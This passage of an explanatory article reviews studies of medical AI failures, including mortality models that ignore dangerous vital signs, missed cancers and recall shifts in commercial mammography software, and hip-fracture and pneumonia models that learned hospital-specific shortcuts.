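According to the study's abstract, the mortality models "fail to recognize 66% of the injuries", but the main text does not show the calculation. The figure probably comes from tests with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses. Both LSTMs were wrong on about two-thirds of these tests (33.3% correct), while logistic regression was right on all of them. If this reading is correct, the 66% applies to only two of the three models and does not cover vital signs such as blood pressure.

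Some of the predictions in these tests were inconsistent with each other. For a patient with normal eye and verbal responses, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a mortality risk of 0.01 with no motor response and 0.58 with a weak, abnormal one, although having no motor response is worse.

Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* reported that the models recognised an average of 34% of injuries. Virginia Tech made the broader claim that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if hospitals used current models. The study cannot support that claim, because constructed records are not a representative sample of patients and the researchers did not test any hospital's actual system.

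### Cancer survival

Pias and colleagues also tested models that predict whether a cancer patient will survive for five years, trained on 248,751 breast cancer and 205,555 lung cancer records from SEER, a US cancer registry. The breast cancer model, a small neural network, raised no alarm for a tumour of any size. It raised no alarm for patients with one to nine cancerous lymph nodes either, but raised one for 74% of those with more. When tumour size, lymph nodes and grade (how abnormal the cells look) were all at their worst, it raised an alarm for at least 90% of the test patients. The lung cancer model raised alarms in 80% of the tumour-size tests and 93% of the lymph-node tests. However, 84% of the lung cancer patients in the data had died, so high risk was the norm.

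The breast cancer results are weaker evidence than the intensive-care ones because many of the labels are doubtful. The researchers expected an alarm for every test patient with a grade of 2, 3 or 4. But in their data, 66,121 of 81,749 patients with grade 3 cancer (81%) survived for five years, so a model that raises no alarm for most such patients is usually right. The tumour sizes also went up to an unrealistic 986 millimetres. The lack of any alarm for large but realistic tumours is harder to justify.

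### Responsiveness and robustness

Pias and colleagues use "responsiveness" for the ability the models lacked, which is to change their output when a patient's condition changes substantially. Robustness means keeping the output stable when the input changes in a way that should not matter, for example through measurement noise. A mortality model needs both, so its score should stay about the same when the breathing rate is 16 instead of 15, and rise when the rate is 42.

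Training for robustness can damage responsiveness. One common measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where f is the model's score. A small L means that the score can change only slowly. In the example above, the expected risk rises from 0.03 at 15 breaths to 0.75 at 42, an average of 0.027 per breath. If training limited the change to 0.005 per breath, the score at 42 could be at most 0.03 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.165. That is below the operating point, so the model could not raise an alarm. Pias and colleagues warn of this effect but did not test it.

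A model that reacts strongly to every reading can also do harm, because it will raise a false alarm when an oxygen sensor slips off a finger. Developers therefore have to decide which changes should matter. Shortcut learning is the opposite of failing to react to dangerous vital signs, because the model reacts to something it should ignore. Researchers can test for shortcuts by editing images.

### How training data can cause a flat response

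Most readings in MIMIC-III are near the middle of their range, so the training data contain few extreme values. Average readings also differ little by outcome. Mean systolic pressure was 117 in patients who died and 121 in those who survived, and mean temperature was 36.9 °C in both groups. The researchers filled gaps in the record with the patient's last reading or, if there was none, a normal value. An extra input marked the filled-in values, but they may still have weakened the link between normal values and good health.

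Deaths are also rare, and training usually minimises the average error, most of which comes from survivors. Average measures can likewise reveal little about how well a model predicts deaths. *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025) covers patients who had a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. One of its models was well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks matched the actual death rates, but it identified almost none of the patients who died. Adding artificial records of fatal cases to the training data raised another model's sensitivity to only 10%.

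Pias and colleagues tried three similar remedies. Two create artificial death cases by blending existing ones, and the third gives each death more weight. None reliably made the models react to dangerous values. Blending cannot add much new information, because the artificial patients stay close to the range of the real ones. Changing what the training rewards may work better. *Aiming for Relevance* (2024) found that models for forecasting vital signs did better on clinically important events when the training gave those events more weight.

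Even in a large dataset, treatment can hide how dangerous a vital sign is. Staff usually act when a reading becomes dangerous, and *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) notes that early, appropriate treatment is associated with better outcomes. The data may therefore show a dangerous reading followed by survival.

The best-known example is a pneumonia model from the 1990s that learned from patient data that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and that fewer patients with asthma died because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective.

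In a hypothetical hospital, 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 20% would die under ordinary care, but intensive care lowers the rate to 5%. A model trained on these outcomes would predict that patients with asthma have half the risk of those without it. If the hospital relied on the model and sent patients with asthma home, their death rate could rise to 20% or more.

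The asthma rule is a shortcut because the link between asthma and survival comes from the treatment and would disappear without it. It also produces an obvious error, since no competent clinician would consider asthma protective. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer type of model whose structure lets people see and remove the effect of each feature. The pattern could have gone unnoticed in a less transparent model.

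### Whether the test patients are a fair test

Some of the test patients could hardly exist, since nobody lives for two days with a heart rate of 21 and an oxygen level of 34%. Pias and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much one set of values would have to shift to match another, to measure how far their test patients were from the training data. The distance was 33.4 for test patients with six altered vital signs, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test data. The researchers concede that this gap makes poor results somewhat expected, but argue that the test patients represent conditions that could occur in real life.

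That defence works for part of the study. The danger range for oxygen saturation starts at 90%, and intensive-care staff regularly see patients below that level, yet neither LSTM appears to have flagged any value in it. The diastolic results are less convincing. Pias and colleagues treat a diastolic pressure below 60 as critical, but survivors in MIMIC-III averaged only 61.6, and three of the five "healthy" starting patients averaged between 55 and 56. A model may have been correct to give such patients a low risk.

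A more fundamental objection is that a mortality model predicts what happens to patients under treatment, not how ill they are. Low blood glucose can kill, but staff can correct it within minutes by giving sugar. If nearly all such patients recover, a low predicted risk of death is accurate.

Whether this makes the models acceptable depends on what a hospital uses them for. Comparing death rates between hospitals requires predictions of risk under usual care, but the same predictions are unsafe in an alarm that helps decide who gets treatment, because a low score could lead staff to withhold the care that made the score low. Pias and colleagues have alarms in mind, so the objection does not make the models safe for that purpose. It does affect the remedy, since training on more data of the same kind would only capture the effect of treatment more precisely. Comparing death rates among real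 patients with and without a given dangerous reading would help to show which explanation applies. The flat response reflects the data if the rates are similar, but if they differ, the model has missed a real pattern.

Models can also do better on real patients than these tests suggest, because several signs usually worsen together. In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026), each of three model types identified more than 90% of the patients who died when the researchers used the highest of five predictions, with about three false alarms for every correct one. One patient's predicted risk never rose above 18%, and laboratory values do not always clearly reflect a patient's decline, according to the study. *MultiCardioNet* (2026) cites a review in which statistical and machine-learning models had a mean AUC of 0.80,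 versus 0.73 for traditional warning scores that add points for each abnormal sign. A model can therefore rank real patients better than a simple score and still fail to react to a dangerous reading that the simple score would count.

### Later tests and attempted repairs

No independent team appears to have repeated the study, but Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, ran a similar test on eight large language models, the type of system behind chatbots. They took hospital notes on 1,001 intensive-care patients, changed one vital sign at a time and measured how often the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction. If the predicted risk changed at random, it would move in that direction about half the time. The average was 67% with full notes and 88% with short summaries containing only vital signs and demographic details.

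The researchers suspect that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Some dilution is reasonable, since a clinician would weigh one reading against the rest of the note. The researchers' severity scale is also debatable, because it rates a systolic pressure of 120 to 139 as worse than one of 90 to 119.

A change in the right direction can still be too small to matter. On full notes, Phi4-14B had the highest share of changes in the right direction, 73%, but its prediction switched between death and survival in only 0.9% of cases. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a model reacted to dangerous vital signs. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy on the short summaries, 93%, but a model that predicted survival for every patient would have matched it, because 7% of the patients died.

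Pias and colleagues suggest checking patients against fixed medical rules before running a model, so that the most obvious cases never depend on it. In his dissertation, Pias instead trained models with a penalty for breaking medical rules. These models detected severely abnormal glucose levels with 94–99% accuracy. Some improvement was to be expected, since the penalty and the test patients both rely on medical danger ranges. Only a test on real patients could show whether the models also became better at predicting deaths.

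## Commercial imaging systems in routine use

Hospitals already use commercial software to read mammograms, chest X-rays and X-rays for fractures, so an obvious error by this software can affect an ordinary patient. But most evidence about such errors comes from researchers who ran the software on stored images, where its output could not change anyone's care.

### Breast cancers that a mammography system missed

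In a study published in *Radiology* in June 2025, Ok Hee Woo, Sung Eun Song and colleagues at Korea University in Seoul ran one such product, Lunit Insight MMG, on mammograms from 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. According to Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*, the software failed to mark the right location for 154 of the cancers (14%).

Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the software had missed classed each cancer as "actionable" (in effect, it looked suspicious enough to investigate) or "under threshold". They judged 95 of the 154 missed cancers (61.7%) actionable. Readers who knew about the misses then looked for a reason for each one. In this table, the counts for all misses come from percentages in *Invasive Breast Cancers Missed by AI Screening of Mammograms* (2025), an unofficial summary with the same title as the paper.

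| Reason for the miss | Actionable misses | All misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dense breast tissue over the tumour | 56 | 111 |
| Tumour outside the main glandular area | 22 | 25 |
| Distorted tissue without a clear lump | 12 | 13 |
| Faint, shapeless calcium deposits | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **95** | **154** |

Dense tissue can hide tumours because both appear white on a mammogram. The radiologists considered only half of the cancers hidden this way actionable, compared with 22 of the 25 cancers outside the main glandular area. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that the latter were most often in the layer of fat behind the gland or the area behind the nipple. Fat appears dark, so a tumour in it may stand out, and these misses are probably the best candidates for obvious errors.

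However, hindsight may have inflated the number, and an "actionable" cancer was not necessarily an obvious one. The radiologists did not know how the software had done, but every woman in the study had cancer. A reader who knows or guesses this will search harder and more readily call a faint shadow suspicious than one working through a screening list where about 99 in 100 women are healthy. According to *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, published in 2022, researchers who look back at earlier mammograms class between 25% and 40% of screen-detected cancers as missed, depending on how they conduct the review.

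Some reviewers also separate faint signs from obvious ones. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) classifies reading errors separately from "minimal signs-actionable" cancers, so a cancer can be actionable and still hard to see. To correct for hindsight, researchers could mix the 154 missed cancers into a much larger set of healthy mammograms and count how many radiologists recalled each woman.

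At least one of the misses looks hard to excuse. The software gave a low score to a 1.1 cm mass with spiky edges, a classic sign of cancer, in a 42-year-old woman without symptoms. The team attributed this to dense tissue obscuring the mass, but all three radiologists had rated it suspicious. Another product, Transpara, has missed similar tumours. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* lists seven cancers that it missed in work that Lang published in 2021, and six were spiky masses in women with dense breasts.

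About 82% of the cancers that Lunit's software missed measured 2 cm or less, compared with 61% of those it detected. *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* (Hall, 2025) reports that the missed cancers had also spread to the armpit lymph nodes less often (18.2% versus 31.1%) and occurred in younger women (mean age 49.7 versus 55.1). The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors, and 14.5% of triple-negative ones, but only 9.0% of HER2-enriched cancers, which often contain visible calcium deposits. According to the unofficial summary, 85.1% of the missed cancers and 69.0% of the detected ones were in dense breasts. The software therefore missed about 17% of the cancers in dense breasts and 7% of the others.

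The study could not measure a false-alarm rate because it included no healthy women. It also does not show that radiologists would have done better overall. Song says in the Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists had missed about one-third of the same 154 cancers. No published account describes a test for shortcut learning. The reasons in the table describe what people saw in the images, not what the software used.

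### Whether software's misses are more serious

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared the severity of misses by software and radiologists on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged that 1,231 of the X-rays showed something remarkable. The original hospital reports had missed 158 of these, so the researchers set a commercial system's operating point so that it missed the same number. Another radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report.

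| Grade | What the grading radiologist would do | Missed by software | Missed in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Call the referring doctor at once, check that someone has acted, or state that the patient needs follow-up imaging | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | Report the finding and expect someone to act on it | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | Report the finding but expect no action | 80 | 100 |
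| **Total** | | **158** | **158** |

The software made nearly twice as many critical misses as the radiologists, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). Plesner suggests in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation and the software does not. Radiologists may also have deliberately left some trivial findings out of their reports. If so, the researchers allowed the software more misses because of those omissions, and some of the extra misses would have been critical.

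The grades measure consequences, not how easy a finding is to see. One critical miss was a barely visible new rib fracture that the radiologist's report had also left out. The result does not show that the software's errors were more obvious, and the researchers did not test for a shortcut. A hospital could also use a lower operating point. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, the software's rate of critical misses was no higher than that of the reports. At 98%, it could still have cleared 385 of the 730 unremarkable X-rays.

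In two mammography studies, by contrast, the cancers that software missed tended to be less visible or smaller than those that human readers missed. For *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists rated 11 cancers that human readers had missed and 15 that software had missed. They described the cancers missed by humans as very visible in 26.0% of their ratings, compared with 17.1% for those missed by software. Each cancer was rated 14 times, so these percentages are based on few cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the eight cancers that the software missed were on average about two-thirds the size of the 15 that at least one human first reader missed.

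*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It used records of 115,973 British women to simulate replacing one of the two usual human readers with Google's mammography system. The human and the software together missed 40 cancers that two humans had found, 35 of them high-risk, but found 231 that two humans had missed, 215 of them high-risk. The 40 cancers were therefore about as serious as the 231. Several of the researchers work for Google, and the result depends on assumptions about how humans would settle disagreements with the software.

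The chest and breast results may differ because the tasks are different. Someone reading a screening mammogram is looking for one disease, whereas a chest X-ray can show dozens of findings, from trivial to urgent, and a radiologist can use the patient's history to decide which ones matter.

### Errors on X-rays that almost every radiologist read correctly

*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring obvious errors directly than a severity grade or an "actionable" rating does, because 26 radiologists read every X-ray independently and without knowing the diagnosis. All 26 had passed the UK's specialist radiology examination within the previous year. They and a commercial system, Smarturgences, took 10 mock versions of the examination's rapid-reporting test, with 300 X-rays in total,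 about half of them normal. Christensen and colleagues later tested Smarturgences on hip fractures.

More than 90% of the radiologists were right on 148 of the X-rays. The software was wrong on 14 of those (9%, 95% confidence interval about 5% to 15%). Four of the errors were misses. Two of these were broken bones in the middle of the foot that all 26 radiologists had found, and a third was Paget's disease of the pelvis, which the software's training had not covered. The other ten were false alarms. In one, the software reported a broken upper arm on a child's X-ray that all 26 radiologists had read as normal.

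The software had labelled six of the ten false alarms as doubtful. Ignoring doubtful findings would have removed those six but turned nine correct detections into misses, raising the number of errors from 14 to 17.

The 9% is not an error rate for everyday practice. The mock examinations were harder than the real one, and the 148 X-rays were by definition ones that people did well on, which puts the software at a disadvantage. The software was right on 10 of the 20 X-rays that most radiologists got wrong.

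The software is not certified for X-rays of the abdomen, skull or spine, and it should have rejected 42 of the study's 300 X-rays. It rejected 41. On the other, a normal abdominal X-ray of a child, it wrongly reported a possible pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) at the base of the right lung.

An abdominal X-ray can include the lowest part of the lungs, so the report is more plausible than it first seems. Five of the 26 radiologists also misread the image, although not necessarily in the same way. The software's main failure was accepting an unsuitable image for diagnosis. It needed a check to reject such images, just as the hip-fracture system needed one to exclude hips with metal implants. Shelmerdine and colleagues did not test whether a shortcut caused any of these errors. The difference between the abdominal X-ray and the training images is enough to explain the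 error on that image.

### A software update that tripled recalls

A system can also start to behave differently even though nobody has changed it. In a 2023 study, researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial mammogram reader, on images from 55,916 women who had attended routine screening in the Grampian region of Scotland between 2016 and 2019. The screening service had recalled 5.0% of them for further tests. Mia would have recalled 47.7% at the operating point preset by its manufacturer, Kheiron. It ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the operating point did not suit the local machines and produced false alarms. The hip detector at Stanford had a similar problem, but it missed fractures instead.

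Kheiron used some of the local images to recalculate the operating point, raising it from 0.1117 to 0.2938. The researchers then noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five mammography machines, at a different time on each. Technical data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the update | After the update |
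|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The staggered dates are strong evidence that the update caused the jump, because a change in which women attended would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The human reader's recall rate hardly changed. Kheiron then set separate operating points, 0.2712 for images taken before the update and 0.4319 for images taken after it. On the 45,444 screening visits not used for this adjustment, Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0%. Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader, who recalled 5.4% of the women.

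Google's system had a similar problem with the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian. Kelly and colleagues found that the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that model, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. This is weaker evidence than the Grampian update because different women were examined on each model.

### How the same patient can get a different result

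Between the patient and the decision to recall her, there are four steps:

1. X-rays pass through the breast, and a detector records how much gets through.
2. The machine's software turns this recording into a picture, for example by adjusting contrast and sharpening edges.
3. The AI system calculates a score from the picture.
4. The system recommends recall if the score reaches the operating point.

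If z is the breast, g the machine's image processing, f the AI model and t the operating point, the system recalls the woman when f(g(z)) ≥ t. The Grampian update caused an acquisition shift by replacing g with a different function, h. The score became f(h(z)), which can differ from f(g(z)) even though the woman and the model are the same. Manufacturers also process images differently. The examples in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* range from Hologic's, which emphasise sharp features most, to Siemens's, which emphasise soft features most.

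The scores in this example are invented, but the operating points are the two that Kheiron set.

| Woman | Score before update | Score after update | Recall before, at 0.2712 | Recall after, at 0.2712 | Recall after, at 0.4319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cancer) | 0.70 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (healthy) | 0.26 | 0.41 | No | Yes | No |
| C (healthy) | 0.20 | 0.33 | No | Yes | No |
| D (healthy) | 0.12 | 0.22 | No | No | No |

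The AUC does not change, but the number of recalls triples. In screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that the readers find, so almost all the scores just below the operating point belong to healthy women. Even a modest rise in scores can therefore cause many false alarms.

A change in how mammograms are taken can affect AI software without affecting radiologists, so a stable recall rate among radiologists does not guarantee that the software still performs as well. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with an ensemble of AI models on 28,278 mammograms. Higher X-ray exposure reduced the ensemble's specificity but had no clear effect on the radiologists', whose specificity fell instead with firmer breast compression, which had no clear effect on the ensemble.

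Neither the Aberdeen team nor Kelly and colleagues tested whether a shortcut contributed. Sharper edges can make normal tissue look more like a tumour, so the software update could raise scores even from a model that looks only at breast tissue. Scores would also rise if the model had learned to treat sharpness itself as a sign of cancer, which could happen if many of the cancers in its training data came from machines that produced sharper images. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many cancers in the training data came from each type of machine, and to process the same raw recordings with both versions of the software.

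### Monitoring before diagnoses are known

A hospital can notice a change like the one in Grampian long before it knows who has cancer. It can record the machine's model and software version for every image and track image statistics such as average brightness, contrast and sharpness. These would reveal a change in the input but not whether it affects the AI's output. The distribution of the AI's scores would show that, and it can shift before many patients' scores have crossed the operating point. The recall rate measures the effect on patients directly.

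Recall rates can reveal a large change quickly. If a service screens 500 women a week and the software normally recalls 5%, it will recall about 25 a week, though the number will usually vary by chance between 15 and 35. If the rate triples, the software will recall about 75 women in the first week.

Kelly and colleagues used this method when they ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They wanted the software's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the human rate, so they changed the operating point. The software's rate then fell to 6.7% and 10%, while first human readers recalled 4.7% at both services, so the gap at the second service was still more than five points.

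Recall rates can also change without any fault in the software. In the team's earlier data, human first readers recalled 11.8% of women attending for the first time but 5.5% of all women, while the software recalled 7.1% and 6.5% respectively. The software's rate was lower than the human rate for first visits but higher overall, so a week with many first-time attendees could narrow or reverse the overall gap.

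Disagreements between software and radiologists are another possible signal, but most are unimportant. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024), software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports and found discrepancies in 5,289. After two rounds of review, only 35 of these, about one in 150, proved to be clinically relevant findings that the reports had missed. To find the software's own obvious errors, a hospital would also have to review cases where the radiologist reported something the software had not.

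### What needs confirmed diagnoses

None of these signals measures the software's sensitivity. A system could keep the same recall rate while flagging the wrong women, and a single missed fracture would not noticeably change any of the signals. Measuring sensitivity requires confirmed diagnoses, which are slow to arrive in cancer screening. British women attend every three years, so Kelly and colleagues followed them for 39 months to include cancers that appeared between visits or at the next one.

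Cancers are also rare. At eight screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, a service that screens 500 women a week will find about four a week. If the software's sensitivity dropped from 90% to 75%, it would flag an average of 3 of those four instead of 3.6, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance in a week. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in a subgroup takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which they equate to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the rate in their own data, finding that many cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

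Large programmes can collect enough cases to measure average results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI support and 5.7 when they did not, with nearly the same recall rate. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed. Someone would still have to review the images, as in Adelaide and Seoul, to find out whether any of the missed cancers were obvious.

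### Adverse-event reports and regulation

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. These adverse-event reports work well for a striking single failure, such as a missed displaced fracture that leaves a patient untreated, provided someone notices the error and connects it with the software.

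Other errors are less likely to produce a report. A woman whose cancer the software missed may not learn of it for years, and by then the miss may look like the radiologist's error. If the Grampian service had relied on Mia, the update would have sent many healthy women for unnecessary tests, probably without seriously injuring any of them. Nobody has a reason to complain about a correct diagnosis that came from a shortcut. The reports also omit the number of patients the software examined, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

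In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request does not by itself oblige manufacturers or hospitals to monitor anything. Kelly and colleagues also point to predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make to a system and how it will test them. Such a plan could cover a new operating point for Mia, but it would not have prevented the problem in Grampian, because the update was to another company's mammography machines and Mia's manufacturer would first have had to find out about it.

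According to Kelly and colleagues, Britain's national breast screening programme requires two human readers, so it would have to change its guidelines before an AI system could replace one of them. They add that a second human reader would still have to be available after that change, because the software cannot process every case.

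## Fracture, pneumonia and COVID-19 models that relied on the hospital

Nobody has traced the errors of these commercial systems to a shortcut. The best-known evidence that diagnostic models learn shortcuts comes from research models for hip fracture, pneumonia and COVID-19 that US teams published between 2018 and 2021. The models' predictions depended partly, and in one case almost entirely, on signs of where, how and why staff had taken each X-ray.

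### A hip-fracture model that failed on matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York and tested it on 5,970 others (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The X-rays came from 12 machines by four manufacturers and were of emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients.

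The researchers also collected five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the machine, the department and the priority of the order. They trained similar models to predict each of these from the image alone, and every model did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the machine, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the order was a priority, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself.

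Many of these facts also predict fractures. A model given only hospital-process facts had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

To test whether the fracture model relied on such facts, the researchers built matched test sets. Each contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without. They matched each fracture case with the unfractured case most similar to it on a given set of facts.

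| How the researchers chose X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient facts | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process facts | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last result is 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance.

### Why a fall to chance points to a shortcut

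Matching changes only which healthy hips the fractures are compared with; the model and the fractures stay the same. When both groups come from the same machines, a model that detects broken bone should still give the fractures higher scores, but a model that detects only the machine cannot separate the two groups.

Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to every X-ray from the emergency department's machine and 0 to all others. When a model has only two possible scores, many pairs of patients tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is then

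AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

where the true positive rate is the share of diseased patients who get the higher score and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who do. If 80% of the fractures and 24% of the healthy hips come from the emergency machine, the AUC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.24) / 2 = 0.78. After matching, 80% of the healthy hips also come from that machine, and the AUC drops to (1 + 0.80 − 0.80) / 2 = 0.50.

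Matching can also make the task harder for a model that uses no shortcut. Matched controls are older and more likely to have fallen than random controls, and their bones may look more like those of patients with fractures. That could lower the AUC somewhat, but it should not make a visible break undetectable. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on the Adelaide hip-fracture detector, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. They had fewer variables to match on there, so the test was less strict.

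The matched tests do not show exactly what the Mount Sinai model relied on. The researchers did not match on hospital processes alone, and matching on patient facts also equalised the odds of fracture on the two most-used machines. Some of the patient facts are also medically relevant, since falls cause fractures. But software that only indicates that the patient probably fell is of little use to a radiologist who wants to know whether the bone is broken.

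The Mount Sinai model's reliance on these facts may have been a result, not the cause, of the fact that it could hardly detect fractures. Its training set contained only 572 of them, and the researchers had shrunk each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels. They had also extracted the diagnoses automatically from radiologists' reports, so some images labelled as fractures may not have shown one. The Adelaide detector was trained on many more fractures and used a cropped image of the hip at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Cropping also removes the edges of the X-ray, where markers that identify the machine or hospital often appear.

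### Pneumonia at three institutions

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had found a similar problem in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three institutions.

| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
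| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table gives each model's AUC. An asterisk marks an external result that was significantly worse than the internal one.

| Training data | New patients, same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
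|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695* | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717* | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815* |

Performance was worse in three of five external comparisons. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the other two comparisons could easily have missed a moderate drop.

The combined model's AUC was much higher than those of the single-hospital models only when the test set mixed patients from the two hospitals, where it reached 0.931. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the models trained there.

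### What a model could score by knowing only the hospital

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token was not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

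A network could also tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A model can therefore learn a shortcut even if it is meant for use at only one hospital.

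The paper's figures show how well a pneumonia model could perform using only the patient's hospital. Such a model would ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai patient a score of 1 and every NIH patient a score of 0.

| Source | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai (score 1) | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH (score 0) | 1,353 | 110,767 |
| **Total** | **15,868** | **138,648** |

The true positive rate is 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915, and the false positive rate is 27,881 / 138,648 = 0.201. The AUC is therefore (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for the same rule. They calculated it on the test set only, where the published results imply that about 35.7% of Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia. Using that percentage gives an AUC of about 0.86. A model that uses only the hospital thus gets a higher AUC than either single-hospital model achieved on patients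 from its own hospital.

The hospital can also explain the combined model's 0.931. The next table groups all pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without by the patients' hospitals. It assumes that the model always scores Mount Sinai patients higher than NIH patients and ranks patients from the same hospital as well as it did in the separate tests.

| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
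|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% |

The weighted average is 0.929, almost exactly the reported 0.931. The real model may not have separated the hospitals so completely, but it could have reached that result without being any better at recognising pneumonia.

### Changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital

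The hospitals differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of prevalence. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with five datasets, each containing 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every dataset, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital. The "hospital alone" column gives the result of the AUC formula for the two hospitals' percentages.

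| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Model, same hospitals | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

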